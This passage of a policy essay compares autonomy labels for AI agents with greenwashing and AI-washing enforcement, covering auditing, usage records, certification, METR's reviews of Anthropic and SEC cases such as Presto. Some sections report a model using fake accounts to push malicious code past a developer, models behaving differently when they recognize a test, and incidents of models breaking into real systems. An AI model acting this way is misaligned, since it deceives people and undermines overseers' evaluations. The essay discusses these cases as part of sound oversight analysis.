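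These results also show a limit on gaming, even though they look bad for numeric definitions. A spoiler can move a car from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg, but it can't get a car at 15 mpg over the line. By contrast, a fund manager could move almost any fund from Article 6 to Article 8. Where a cutoff depends on something hard to change, most mislabeled products will be close to the line, and the difference between their true and reported categories will be small.

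How well an autonomy threshold resists mislabeling depends on what it counts. Suppose a shop is audited when people examine fewer than half of its agent's payments. If examining a refund means opening the order and reading the complaint, a shop at 48% can reach 51% with little extra work, but a shop at 2% would have to hire clerks. If one click counts as an examination, the shop at 2% can reach 100% in an afternoon by adding a button that approves everything on the screen.

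Regulators can also reduce the benefit of crossing a threshold. Audit costs could rise gradually with the share of payments that nobody examined, so raising the examined share from 49% to 50% would save very little. Fixed levels are easier to explain and enforce, which is probably why governments keep using them. But if the exact figure were printed beside the level, readers could see when a level 3 agent had qualified with only 50.1%.

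Under the US fuel test rules, a carmaker may repeat a test in the hope of a better result, but it must report all valid results and average them. Companies that test their own agents should have to do the same, since results can vary from run to run and a company could otherwise file the one that suited it.

### Minimum shares and exclusion lists

The fund rules combine positive thresholds with exclusion lists. A positive threshold requires a minimum share of something, such as 80% of assets, while an exclusion list bans something, such as companies that get 1% or more of their revenue from coal. For an agent, "people examine at least half of its payments" is a positive threshold, and "it can't make a payment without approval" is an exclusion.

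| | Positive threshold | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector needs to prove a breach | The whole total, and agreement on what counts | One banned holding or one unapproved payment |
| Cheapest way to comply without real change | Broaden what counts, or shrink the denominator | Choose exclusions that never applied to the product |
| What a true claim leaves out | Anything in the remaining share | How good the rest of the product is |
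| Can software enforce it for an agent? | Rarely, because it is an average over time | Often, by blocking the action |

Exclusions are usually easier to check than a claim that 80% of a portfolio meets some definition. An outsider with a fund's list of holdings and a company's accounts can find a coal producer in a fund that bans coal, and regulators have punished managers who breached exclusions they had promised. Disproving an 80% claim requires classifying enough of the portfolio to show that more than a fifth of it fails, using a definition the manager may have written. ESMA reports that the fossil-fuel exclusions were among the main provisions the fund industry resisted, which suggests that managers expected them to be burdensome.

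But an exclusion can also require almost no change. A technology fund that bans coal probably never owned any, so the ban may not make it any greener. The shop could likewise declare that its refund agent can't prescribe drugs. Exclusions are informative only if a regulator writes the list and picks actions that agents of that kind could otherwise take.

Activity criteria can also contain numeric cutoffs. An oil business that brings in 9% of a company's revenue doesn't trigger a 10% limit, and a company at 11% could sell a few filling stations to get below it. A complete ban on unapproved payments leaves no room for this, but if the ban covers only payments above $100, a shop could split a larger refund into smaller ones. The limit should therefore apply to each customer's total.

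Exclusions can expose overstatement as well. If a company tells investors that its agent completes every refund without human help, a single intervention disproves the claim. "Mostly autonomous" would be much harder to test, so companies that expect scrutiny will prefer it. To prevent such vague answers, a form could offer only the absolute statement and the measured intervention rate.

For agents, exclusions seem better for the most dangerous kinds of access, because one record can disprove the claim and software can often enforce it. Positive thresholds are still necessary for oversight, where the useful fact is how much of the work people examine. Only someone who can see the agent's records can check either kind of claim.

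## Checking the label: raters, auditors and usage records

Fund investors have long paid specialist firms to check companies' green claims. These firms rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and fund managers use the ratings to choose investments. Regulators could rely on similar firms to check AI agents, but independent ESG raters can reach very different conclusions about the same company.

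### Why ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that six leading raters gave the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, was 0.92.

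Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example from ESG | Share of the total | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% | One auditor reads the approval settings, another the approval logs |
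| Scope | Only one rater considers lobbying | 38% | Only one auditor considers access |
| Weights | Raters give the same topic different importance | 6% | One auditor cares more about payments than about order lookups |

A disclosure taxonomy would settle most questions of scope and weight, because the law would decide which facts count. It wouldn't settle measurement unless it also specified the evidence for each answer. Berg and colleagues found another measurement problem, which they call a rater effect: raters who thought well of a company overall tended to give it higher scores in individual categories. An auditor impressed by a shop's access controls might similarly judge its approval records too leniently, so a regulator could assign different auditors to each.

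Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Raters also disagreed more about results than about policies, which are easier to agree on because a rater only has to find the document. Two auditors who read the shop's manual would agree that a clerk approves every refund, even if some refunds go through without approval.

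### Who pays the checker

A checker can also have a reason to be generous. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year certifying a company's agents. If the auditor reports that clerks don't read the refunds, the company can hire someone else next year. The auditor can keep the client without lying, since many findings are close calls that could be decided in the client's favor.

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which should limit this problem, but some raters have owners that sell other services to the companies they rate. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) studied two ESG raters that Moody's and S&P bought in 2019. After the purchases, the raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying the new owners for credit ratings.

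The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made all three changes at once, it can't show which one mattered most.

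The EU has adopted a weaker remedy for ESG raters. Under a regulation that began to apply in July 2026, they need authorization from ESMA, must publish their methods, and can't offer consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity. But a parent company can still own both businesses, and a rated company can still pay for its rating. The regulation also doesn't prescribe a common method, so raters can still measure the same thing in different ways. If a regulator assigned the auditors for AI agents and specified the evidence, it would address both problems.

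### What an inspector can learn from the code

An inspector can read an agent's code without running it, which is cheap and can't cause an accident. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on ten open-source applications that use AutoGen, a framework for building agents. They examined the code that passes messages between the language model, its tools and the user. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Agreement between them is on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

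| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the agents' exchanges | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
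| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | None | 0.47 |

The researchers agreed least about actions, which this taxonomy would count as part of access. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so an inspector who searches only for AutoGen's standard settings may miss some of what the agent can do. Testing what the enforced permissions allow the agent's login to do would be more reliable.

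An auditor can't confirm human involvement from AutoGen's setting for it alone. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until someone stops it, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone. But an agent on "always" can still carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. A shop could truthfully show an inspector the "always" setting on a refund agent that pays customers while the clerk is away.

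One agent in a group can also consult the user while the agents doing the work never do. Cihon and colleagues found this arrangement in two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, but rated Dream Team as higher autonomy and GraphRAG as lower. The user was a fallback in some cases and the main source of input in others, which may explain the difference. If the only question on a disclosure form were whether a human is in the loop, the answer would be "yes" for both.

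The exercise also showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, although one application, Composio, consistently let agents run code outside the container meant to protect the computer. Regulators could therefore influence many products by persuading a few framework makers to choose cautious defaults.

Ten applications are a small sample, and all had public code. A regulator would need legal access to inspect most commercial agents. Even then, an inspector could tell from the code that a payment waits for a click, but not whether the clerk reads anything before clicking. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and agent interact.

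### What usage records add

Usage records capture much of that interaction. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analyzed complete sessions from Claude Code and separate tool calls from agents that its customers had built. Each measure answers a different question:

| Measure | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Whether the user is watching |
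| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Why the user interrupted |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 73% overall; 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Whether that person is supervising |
| Tool calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | Whether the safeguard works |
| Actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% | How much harm each one could do |

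Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. New users check each step before it happens, which leaves little to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they watched.

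Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, since that would slow down the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its data support the view that people can supervise an agent without approving each step. This works well for software, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a programmer can test the result before releasing it. A shop that lets its agent pay refunds and checks them afterwards may not get the money back. It still seems reasonable for a disclosure form to ask what share of payments a person examined beforehand, but for reversible work the form should also give credit for effective monitoring.

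Intervention rates are also hard to interpret on their own. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Alone, this drop could mean that Claude had improved or that staff had stopped paying attention. But Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favors the first explanation. A company that reports an intervention rate should therefore also report how often the work turned out right.

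The reported rate also depends on the unit. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and a task can take many turns. If users interrupt 9% of turns and turns are independent, they will interrupt at least once in 61% of ten-turn tasks (1 − 0.91¹⁰). A company could report 9% to investors and 61% to a regulator. Neither figure is exactly the intervention rate, because some interruptions don't correct the agent. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

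Anthropic used Claude to classify the records, and its researchers found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper limit. The 0.8% of actions that seemed irreversible amount to about 8,000 in a sample of 998,481, though some of these may have been simulations.

No single company has all the records. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and it can't see whether an employee reviews the output later. For the refund agent, the model's supplier has records of the requests, the shop has records of its clerks' approvals, and a payment company has records of the refunds. An auditor could compare all three. If the payment company recorded 10,000 refunds and the shop has approvals for 6,000, the shop's claim that a clerk approves every refund is false.

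### When approval exists only on paper

Matching totals wouldn't prove that anyone had looked at the refunds. Approval is nominal when a human approval step exists on paper but the people responsible for it examine or refuse almost nothing. Suppose the shop's log contains 10,000 approval requests in a month, of which clerks granted 9,970 unchanged, with a median decision time of three seconds.

The decision times are stronger evidence against the shop than the 99.7% approval rate, which could also come from a very good agent. A median of three seconds means that clerks decided at least 5,000 of the 10,000 requests in three seconds or less, too quickly to open an order and read the customer's complaint. The shop therefore can't truthfully report that people examined more than half of its refunds. At about three seconds each, the month's approvals would have taken eight hours and 20 minutes,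 whereas at one minute each they would have taken 167 hours, about a month's work for one full-time clerk.

An auditor can then check whether the approval step caught bad refunds. Suppose the auditor picks 500 of the granted refunds at random, reviews them carefully, and finds that ten should have been refused. That 2% error rate suggests that about 200 bad refunds got through. The clerks refused or changed 30 requests, so even if all 30 were bad, they stopped only about 13% of the bad ones. If the auditor had found no bad refunds, the shop could reasonably argue that its agent was accurate, but its autonomy level would still be wrong, because the level describes who makes the decisions, however good they are.

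Companies would learn to manipulate what the log records. A shop could disable the approval button for 30 seconds, and the log would show a pause for review while the clerks looked at their phones. Planted errors are harder to defeat. A regulator could insert 100 refund requests that any careful clerk would refuse, count how many the clerks caught, and cancel the rest before any money was paid. The shop mustn't know which requests are planted, or it could warn its clerks. Airport security staff face a similar test when software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans.

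### Certificates for autonomy levels

Feng and colleagues propose that developers obtain a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Developers would store the certificate with the agent's other data so another company's agent could read it before working with this one.

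Outside certification is stronger than self-classification because the developer has to persuade someone else, who chooses the tests. It could also discourage overstatement, since a company with a level 3 certificate would find it hard to advertise a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR (which tests leading AI models) or a for-profit company. They don't specify who would pay. If developers could choose among competing for-profit certifiers, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had.

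The certificate would cover only the version that the certifier tested. Requiring renewal after each new tool or environment would only partly solve this, because the developer has to report the change. Outside checks could instead follow a schedule. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risk of misalignment than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. For autonomy levels, unannounced checks would be better still, because a developer that knows the inspection date can add human oversight just beforehand.

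### Products that recognize a test

A product can pass an honestly run test and still break the rules, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

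The researchers caught Volkswagen's cheating because they measured the cars in use and didn't rely on the company's data. More laboratory tests of the same kind wouldn't have caught it. An inspector could test the refund agent in use by posing as a customer and requesting refunds that a clerk should refuse. That wouldn't work for an agent that a company uses only internally, because an outsider couldn't pose as a customer.

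Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model might behave differently under test without its developer intending it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models noticing that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

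An agent that recognizes a test might ask for approval more often than it does in real use, which would lead even an honest certifier to rate its autonomy too low. Inspectors should therefore compare test results with usage records. If the agent asked for approval in 40% of test tasks but only 5% of real ones, the certificate would be unreliable, whatever the cause of the difference.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

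In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 20 October, METR published an outside review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

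Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They weren't relying on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

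Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the argument held together, but they couldn't confirm the facts behind it from Anthropic's own records. An auditor of an autonomy label would be in the same position after reading a shop's account of its approval process without seeing the log. Such a review is still useful, because the auditor can notice when the evidence doesn't support the label.

METR had far more access for a separate project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied unreleased test scores, internal training data and interviews with researchers between August and October. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given access to do so.

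In its public report, Anthropic described a large speed-up that still fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers more certainty than the company had. A company reporting an agent just under the level 4 threshold could overstate its certainty in the same way, which is another reason to print the measured figure and its uncertainty beside the level.

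METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could at least report that it had relied on redacted evidence. Auditors of agents will need a similar right, since companies also have good reason to keep payment limits and fraud checks secret.

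Anthropic has since gone further. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that in October it began giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This makes facts easier to check, but close contact with the company may make it harder for the reviewers to stay detached.

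Even a cooperative company can give a reviewer incomplete data. Before this arrangement, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The outside review helped by making the company look again, but METR couldn't have asked for the missed transcripts without knowing they existed.

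A safeguard can also be missing from part of a company's operations. According to the same August report, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors for eleven months. An auditor who tested the public product would have found the filters working. Auditors of agents should therefore start by listing every place an agent runs and checking that list against sources such as cloud bills and login records.

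### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and will apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, not to a shop that uses one to issue refunds.

If those audits check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily, as OpenAI's dispute over "long-range autonomy" suggests. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the law will recreate the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Annual audits also leave time for a product to change, as OpenAI's models did between February and July 2026.

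Smaller companies would need a cheaper check, which random sampling makes possible. To test a shop's claim that clerks examine half of its refunds, an auditor could draw 400 refunds at random and look for evidence that someone opened each order before approving the refund. The result would usually be within five percentage points of the true share, which is accurate enough to distinguish 50% from 2%. But the auditor has to draw the sample, because a shop allowed to choose would pick refunds that its clerks had examined.

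## What greenwashing and AI-washing cases have punished

An inspector's findings deter a company only if someone acts on them. No law yet sets autonomy levels for AI agents, so nobody has punished a company for misreporting them. But agencies and courts have acted against many inflated claims about green investments and AI. The claims that failed were percentages, promised exclusions, descriptions of how a company worked, and slogans. Companies that settled with the SEC neither admitted nor denied its findings, so no court tested them, but the SEC's orders quote enough internal documents to show how several of the gaps between claims and practice arose.

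### Percentages that counted the wrong things

From 2020 to 2022, the fund manager Invesco told clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", according to the SEC (2024). The phrase was supposed to mean that managers considered ESG factors when choosing investments. But the total included passive exchange-traded funds, whose managers don't consider those factors unless the fund follows an index that selects companies on ESG grounds.

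Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, puts passive funds at about a third of the assets reported. If that means a third of all the assets, and none of those funds qualified, the true ESG-integrated share was at most about 67%. Invesco had coined the term "ESG integrated" and used it in public documents without writing down a definition. Senior staff in the index fund group warned that the classification was a problem. Some employees proposed limiting the company's goal of 100% integration to actively managed strategies and ESG-specific funds, according to JD Supra's *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Making Misleading ESG Claims*, but Invesco didn't make that change.

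The company had a strong reason to want a high number. In 2019 its ESG team estimated that clients with at least $370 billion in assets were at risk of leaving. At a fee of only 0.1%, those clients would have paid the company at least $370 million a year, about 21 times the $17.5 million penalty.

The SEC could prove this number misleading without an official definition because the passive funds didn't fit any reasonable reading of the words. An actively managed fund whose manager glanced at an ESG score once a year would have been much harder to challenge. Without a definition, an agency can exclude cases that clearly don't belong in a percentage, but it can't determine the correct percentage.

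Presto Automation's case is closer to a false report about an agent. Presto sold a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants, and it misled investors about how often humans intervened. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company told investors in January 2023 that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. Five registration statements also said the product eliminated human order taking.

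In the version that ran on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, then read the text and typed every order into the restaurant's system. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff when it calculated the share of orders completed without human intervention. If staff stepped in on five orders out of 100, Presto would report a rate of 95%, although the rate would be zero if it also counted the overseas workers.

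Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022 one of them advised against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied nobody was supervising the system. Three months later another objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and it did so in stages:

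- On 11 October 2023, it disclosed that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders.
- On 17 November, it said that more than 70% of orders required such a worker.
- On 14 December, it explained that the 70% applied only to a few locations testing a newer version. At most of the others, the figure was 100%.

Readers of the November statement could have concluded that the software handled nearly 30% of orders without human help, when in most locations it handled none without help. The December filing also showed that even the narrower rate, which ignored off-site workers, averaged 85% and reached 95% only at certain restaurants.

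Presto's earlier performance rates came from the supplier whose technology ran every unit in use until September 2022. Presto passed them on without checking them or knowing in detail how much human help the supplier used. A shop that buys its refund agent from a software company could easily pass on the supplier's intervention rate in the same way.

Presto raised about $65 million in two share offerings while making these statements. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, points out. The agency had considered the company's finances and cooperation. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares five months before the order.

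Prosecutors allege a cruder version of the same thing at Nate, an app that was supposed to use AI to buy items from any shopping site. In April 2025 the US Justice Department charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the SEC sued him separately. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the app automated more than 90% of purchases, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million. If convicted, Saniger could go to prison, a personal risk that a fine against a bankrupt company doesn't carry.

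Two smaller cases involved numbers that customers relied on. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but for five years it must either publish the definition and calculation method behind any such figure in its marketing or have an independent auditor check the product's performance. Workado advertised that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in 2025 that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance.

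The Texas settlement is the more useful model for agents because it covers the definition as well as the number. Under the same terms in 2022, Presto would have had to print "restaurant staff only" beside its 95% figure.

### Promised exclusions

WisdomTree ran three ESG funds, which together held about $138 million in March 2020. Their prospectuses said the funds excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures", so even a small coal business should have ruled a company out. Yet the funds held a freight railroad that hauled coal and several utilities that distributed natural gas, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024).

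The fault was mostly in the data. One supplier offered five fossil-fuel datasets, and WisdomTree bought those on Arctic exploration, thermal coal and oil sands but not those on shale energy or on oil and gas generally. It then added a second supplier's list of energy companies, which left out gas utilities because the supplier classed them in another sector. If the first supplier had no information on a company's fossil-fuel business, WisdomTree's model let the fund buy its shares unless the company was on the second supplier's list. The tobacco data also had gaps. When the first supplier began checking retailers by hand, the model marked 35 of the funds' holdings for sale.

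WisdomTree had known since at least September 2020 that the funds held fossil-fuel companies, but it didn't revise the prospectuses until November 2022, after an SEC examination. The new text defined fossil-fuel activities as Arctic oil and gas, oil sands and thermal coal, the three categories covered by the data WisdomTree had bought. The US fund kept its gas utilities until the company closed the fund in February 2024. WisdomTree had made its promise accurate by narrowing it, and the order didn't require the company to sell the utilities.

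An NYU database of enforcement actions lists the civil penalty as $4 million, about 3% of the funds' assets at the start. This was much heavier than Invesco's penalty relative to the size of the business involved.

The Australian pension provider Mercer Super advertised seven "Sustainable Plus" options to members who were "deeply committed to sustainability". The securities regulator, ASIC (2023), alleged that Mercer's website said these options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol production and gambling. Investment Magazine's *Mercer Super pays $11.3m greenwashing penalty* (2024) reports that the investments included 15 companies that extracted or sold such fuels, among them the coal producer Whitehaven Coal. Mercer admitted making misleading statements, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million.

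A month later the same court fined Vanguard's Australian business A$12.9 million over an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund with about A$1 billion in assets. Vanguard admitted misleading investors about the fund's exclusion screens (ASIC, 2024). The judge found that roughly 74% of the fund's securities by market value had not been researched or screened (Professional Planner, *Vanguard fined $12.9m for poor screening of ESG fund*, 2024). The court also made Vanguard publish a notice about the penalty (Federal Court of Australia, 2024).

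ASIC had asked for A$21.6 million, but the court gave a 25% discount for cooperation, according to Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million*. In a third case, the pension fund Active Super had to pay a A$10.5 million penalty for investing in companies that its screens were supposed to eliminate or restrict (ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025)).

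WisdomTree and Vanguard both failed by treating investments they knew too little about as acceptable. An agent's payment filter could fail the same way, because its reliability depends on how it handles missing data. For example, a shop might promise that its agent never pays a suspected fraudster without approval, but let the agent automatically pay any customer who isn't in its fraud database.

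### Procedures that left no record

The SEC's case against the US arm of DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, concerned the firm's claims about its investment procedures. DWS had published a policy requiring its analysts to consider ESG factors in their valuations and recommendations. It also advertised a rating tool called the ESG Engine. In a paid magazine article in 2019, a senior manager said that "every" investment team used the tool to make decisions. The firm's reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the published article still said "every".

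According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), some senior portfolio managers had never heard of DWS's ESG policy or weren't sure it applied to them. For a time, the team responsible for ESG integration was one person in Frankfurt who made occasional checks. When a larger team sampled research notes from January to November 2020, only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned ESG, but DWS left the policy on its website.

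The SEC found DWS's marketing misleading because the company lacked the controls to know whether its description was true. DWS's staff realized they couldn't tell whether an analyst had considered ESG factors without mentioning them, but this didn't excuse the company. The law the SEC applied requires only negligence, not intent to deceive, and DWS paid $19 million. By the same reasoning, a shop that tells investors a clerk reviews every refund could be liable if it keeps no records, even if its clerks are conscientious. Such a rule would discourage companies from avoiding bad figures by never collecting them.

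An insider exposed the gap. The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023) attributes the case mainly to Desiree Fixler, the firm's head of sustainability, who had apparently lost her job after disputing statements in its annual report.

From 2019 to 2023, Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, said it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had no such AI capability, and the firm paid $225,000.

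### Slogans

Companies can be fined for vague slogans as well as for the testable claims that Debevoise warns about. In April 2025, Frankfurt prosecutors gave DWS its largest fine, €25 million ($27 million), for advertising that included calling itself a "leader" in ESG and saying that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA". The case covered the same behavior as the SEC's case, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

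Prosecutors accepted that DWS had been changing but said the change wasn't complete. They said that "statements in external relations must not go beyond what can actually be implemented." AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

Disproving the company's slogan took a long investigation. Prosecutors worked on the case for several years with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'* (2025), and investigators raided the company's offices repeatedly. Few regulators would put that much work into investigating a shop that calls its refund agent "highly autonomous".

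In the US, slogans about AI have led to much smaller payments. Global Predictions, an adviser, paid $175,000 for falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and for other violations. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

### What evidence it took

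Counting another FTC settlement, with the software company accessiBe, these cases make 14 concluded actions against 13 companies, since DWS paid twice. The count excludes the charges against Nate's founder because they have not led to a finding.

| Claim that failed | Concluded actions | Main evidence | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percentage or rate | Invesco, Presto, Pieces, Workado | Internal figures and messages, or tests of the product | Only where outsiders could test the product |
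| An exclusion | WisdomTree, Mercer, Vanguard, Active Super | Holdings, and what the screening covered | Often, from a list of holdings |
| A procedure | DWS (US), Delphia | For DWS, a sample of its research notes | Rarely |
| A slogan | DWS (Germany), Global Predictions, DoNotPay | For DWS, years of investigation and several raids | Rarely |
| Compliance with an outside standard | accessiBe | Websites that failed the standard | Yes |

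The exclusion cases support the view that a ban is easier to check than a percentage. But Vanguard's fund shows that a list of holdings isn't always enough to check a ban, because the complaint was mainly about bonds that nobody had examined.

Penalties matched the size of the company more closely than the seriousness of the claim. The SEC collected $40.5 million from DWS, Invesco and WisdomTree for greenwashing. For AI washing, it collected $400,000 from Delphia and Global Predictions and nothing from Presto, although Presto's false claim was the most direct of the six.

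### Whose words the companies broke

AccessiBe is the only one of these companies accused of falling short of an outside standard. It had advertised that its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published set of requirements that help disabled people use websites, so nobody had to argue about what "accessible" meant. The FTC alleged that the tool failed to make basic elements such as menus and images comply, and accessiBe agreed in January 2025 to pay $1 million.

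In the other 13 actions, the agency or court judged the company against its own statements. The SEC relied on WisdomTree's phrase "regardless of revenue measures" and on DWS's published policy, while the Frankfurt prosecutors quoted DWS's slogans. SFDR had been in force for most of the period the German case covered, but the prosecutors' public explanation didn't depend on whether DWS had classified its funds under the right article. After the WisdomTree case, the SEC's acting enforcement director, Sanjay Wadhwa, said advisers must "do what they say and say what they do" (quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Charges WisdomTree Asset Management for ESG Funds*).

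That principle works only against companies that have made specific promises. The D&O Diary observed in 2023 that the SEC's ESG cases had hit companies that tried to look good, while the laggards had escaped. WisdomTree's new definition of fossil fuels shows how a company can respond, and the thin legal frameworks that critics see under California's SB 53 may be another example.

### Overstatement and understatement

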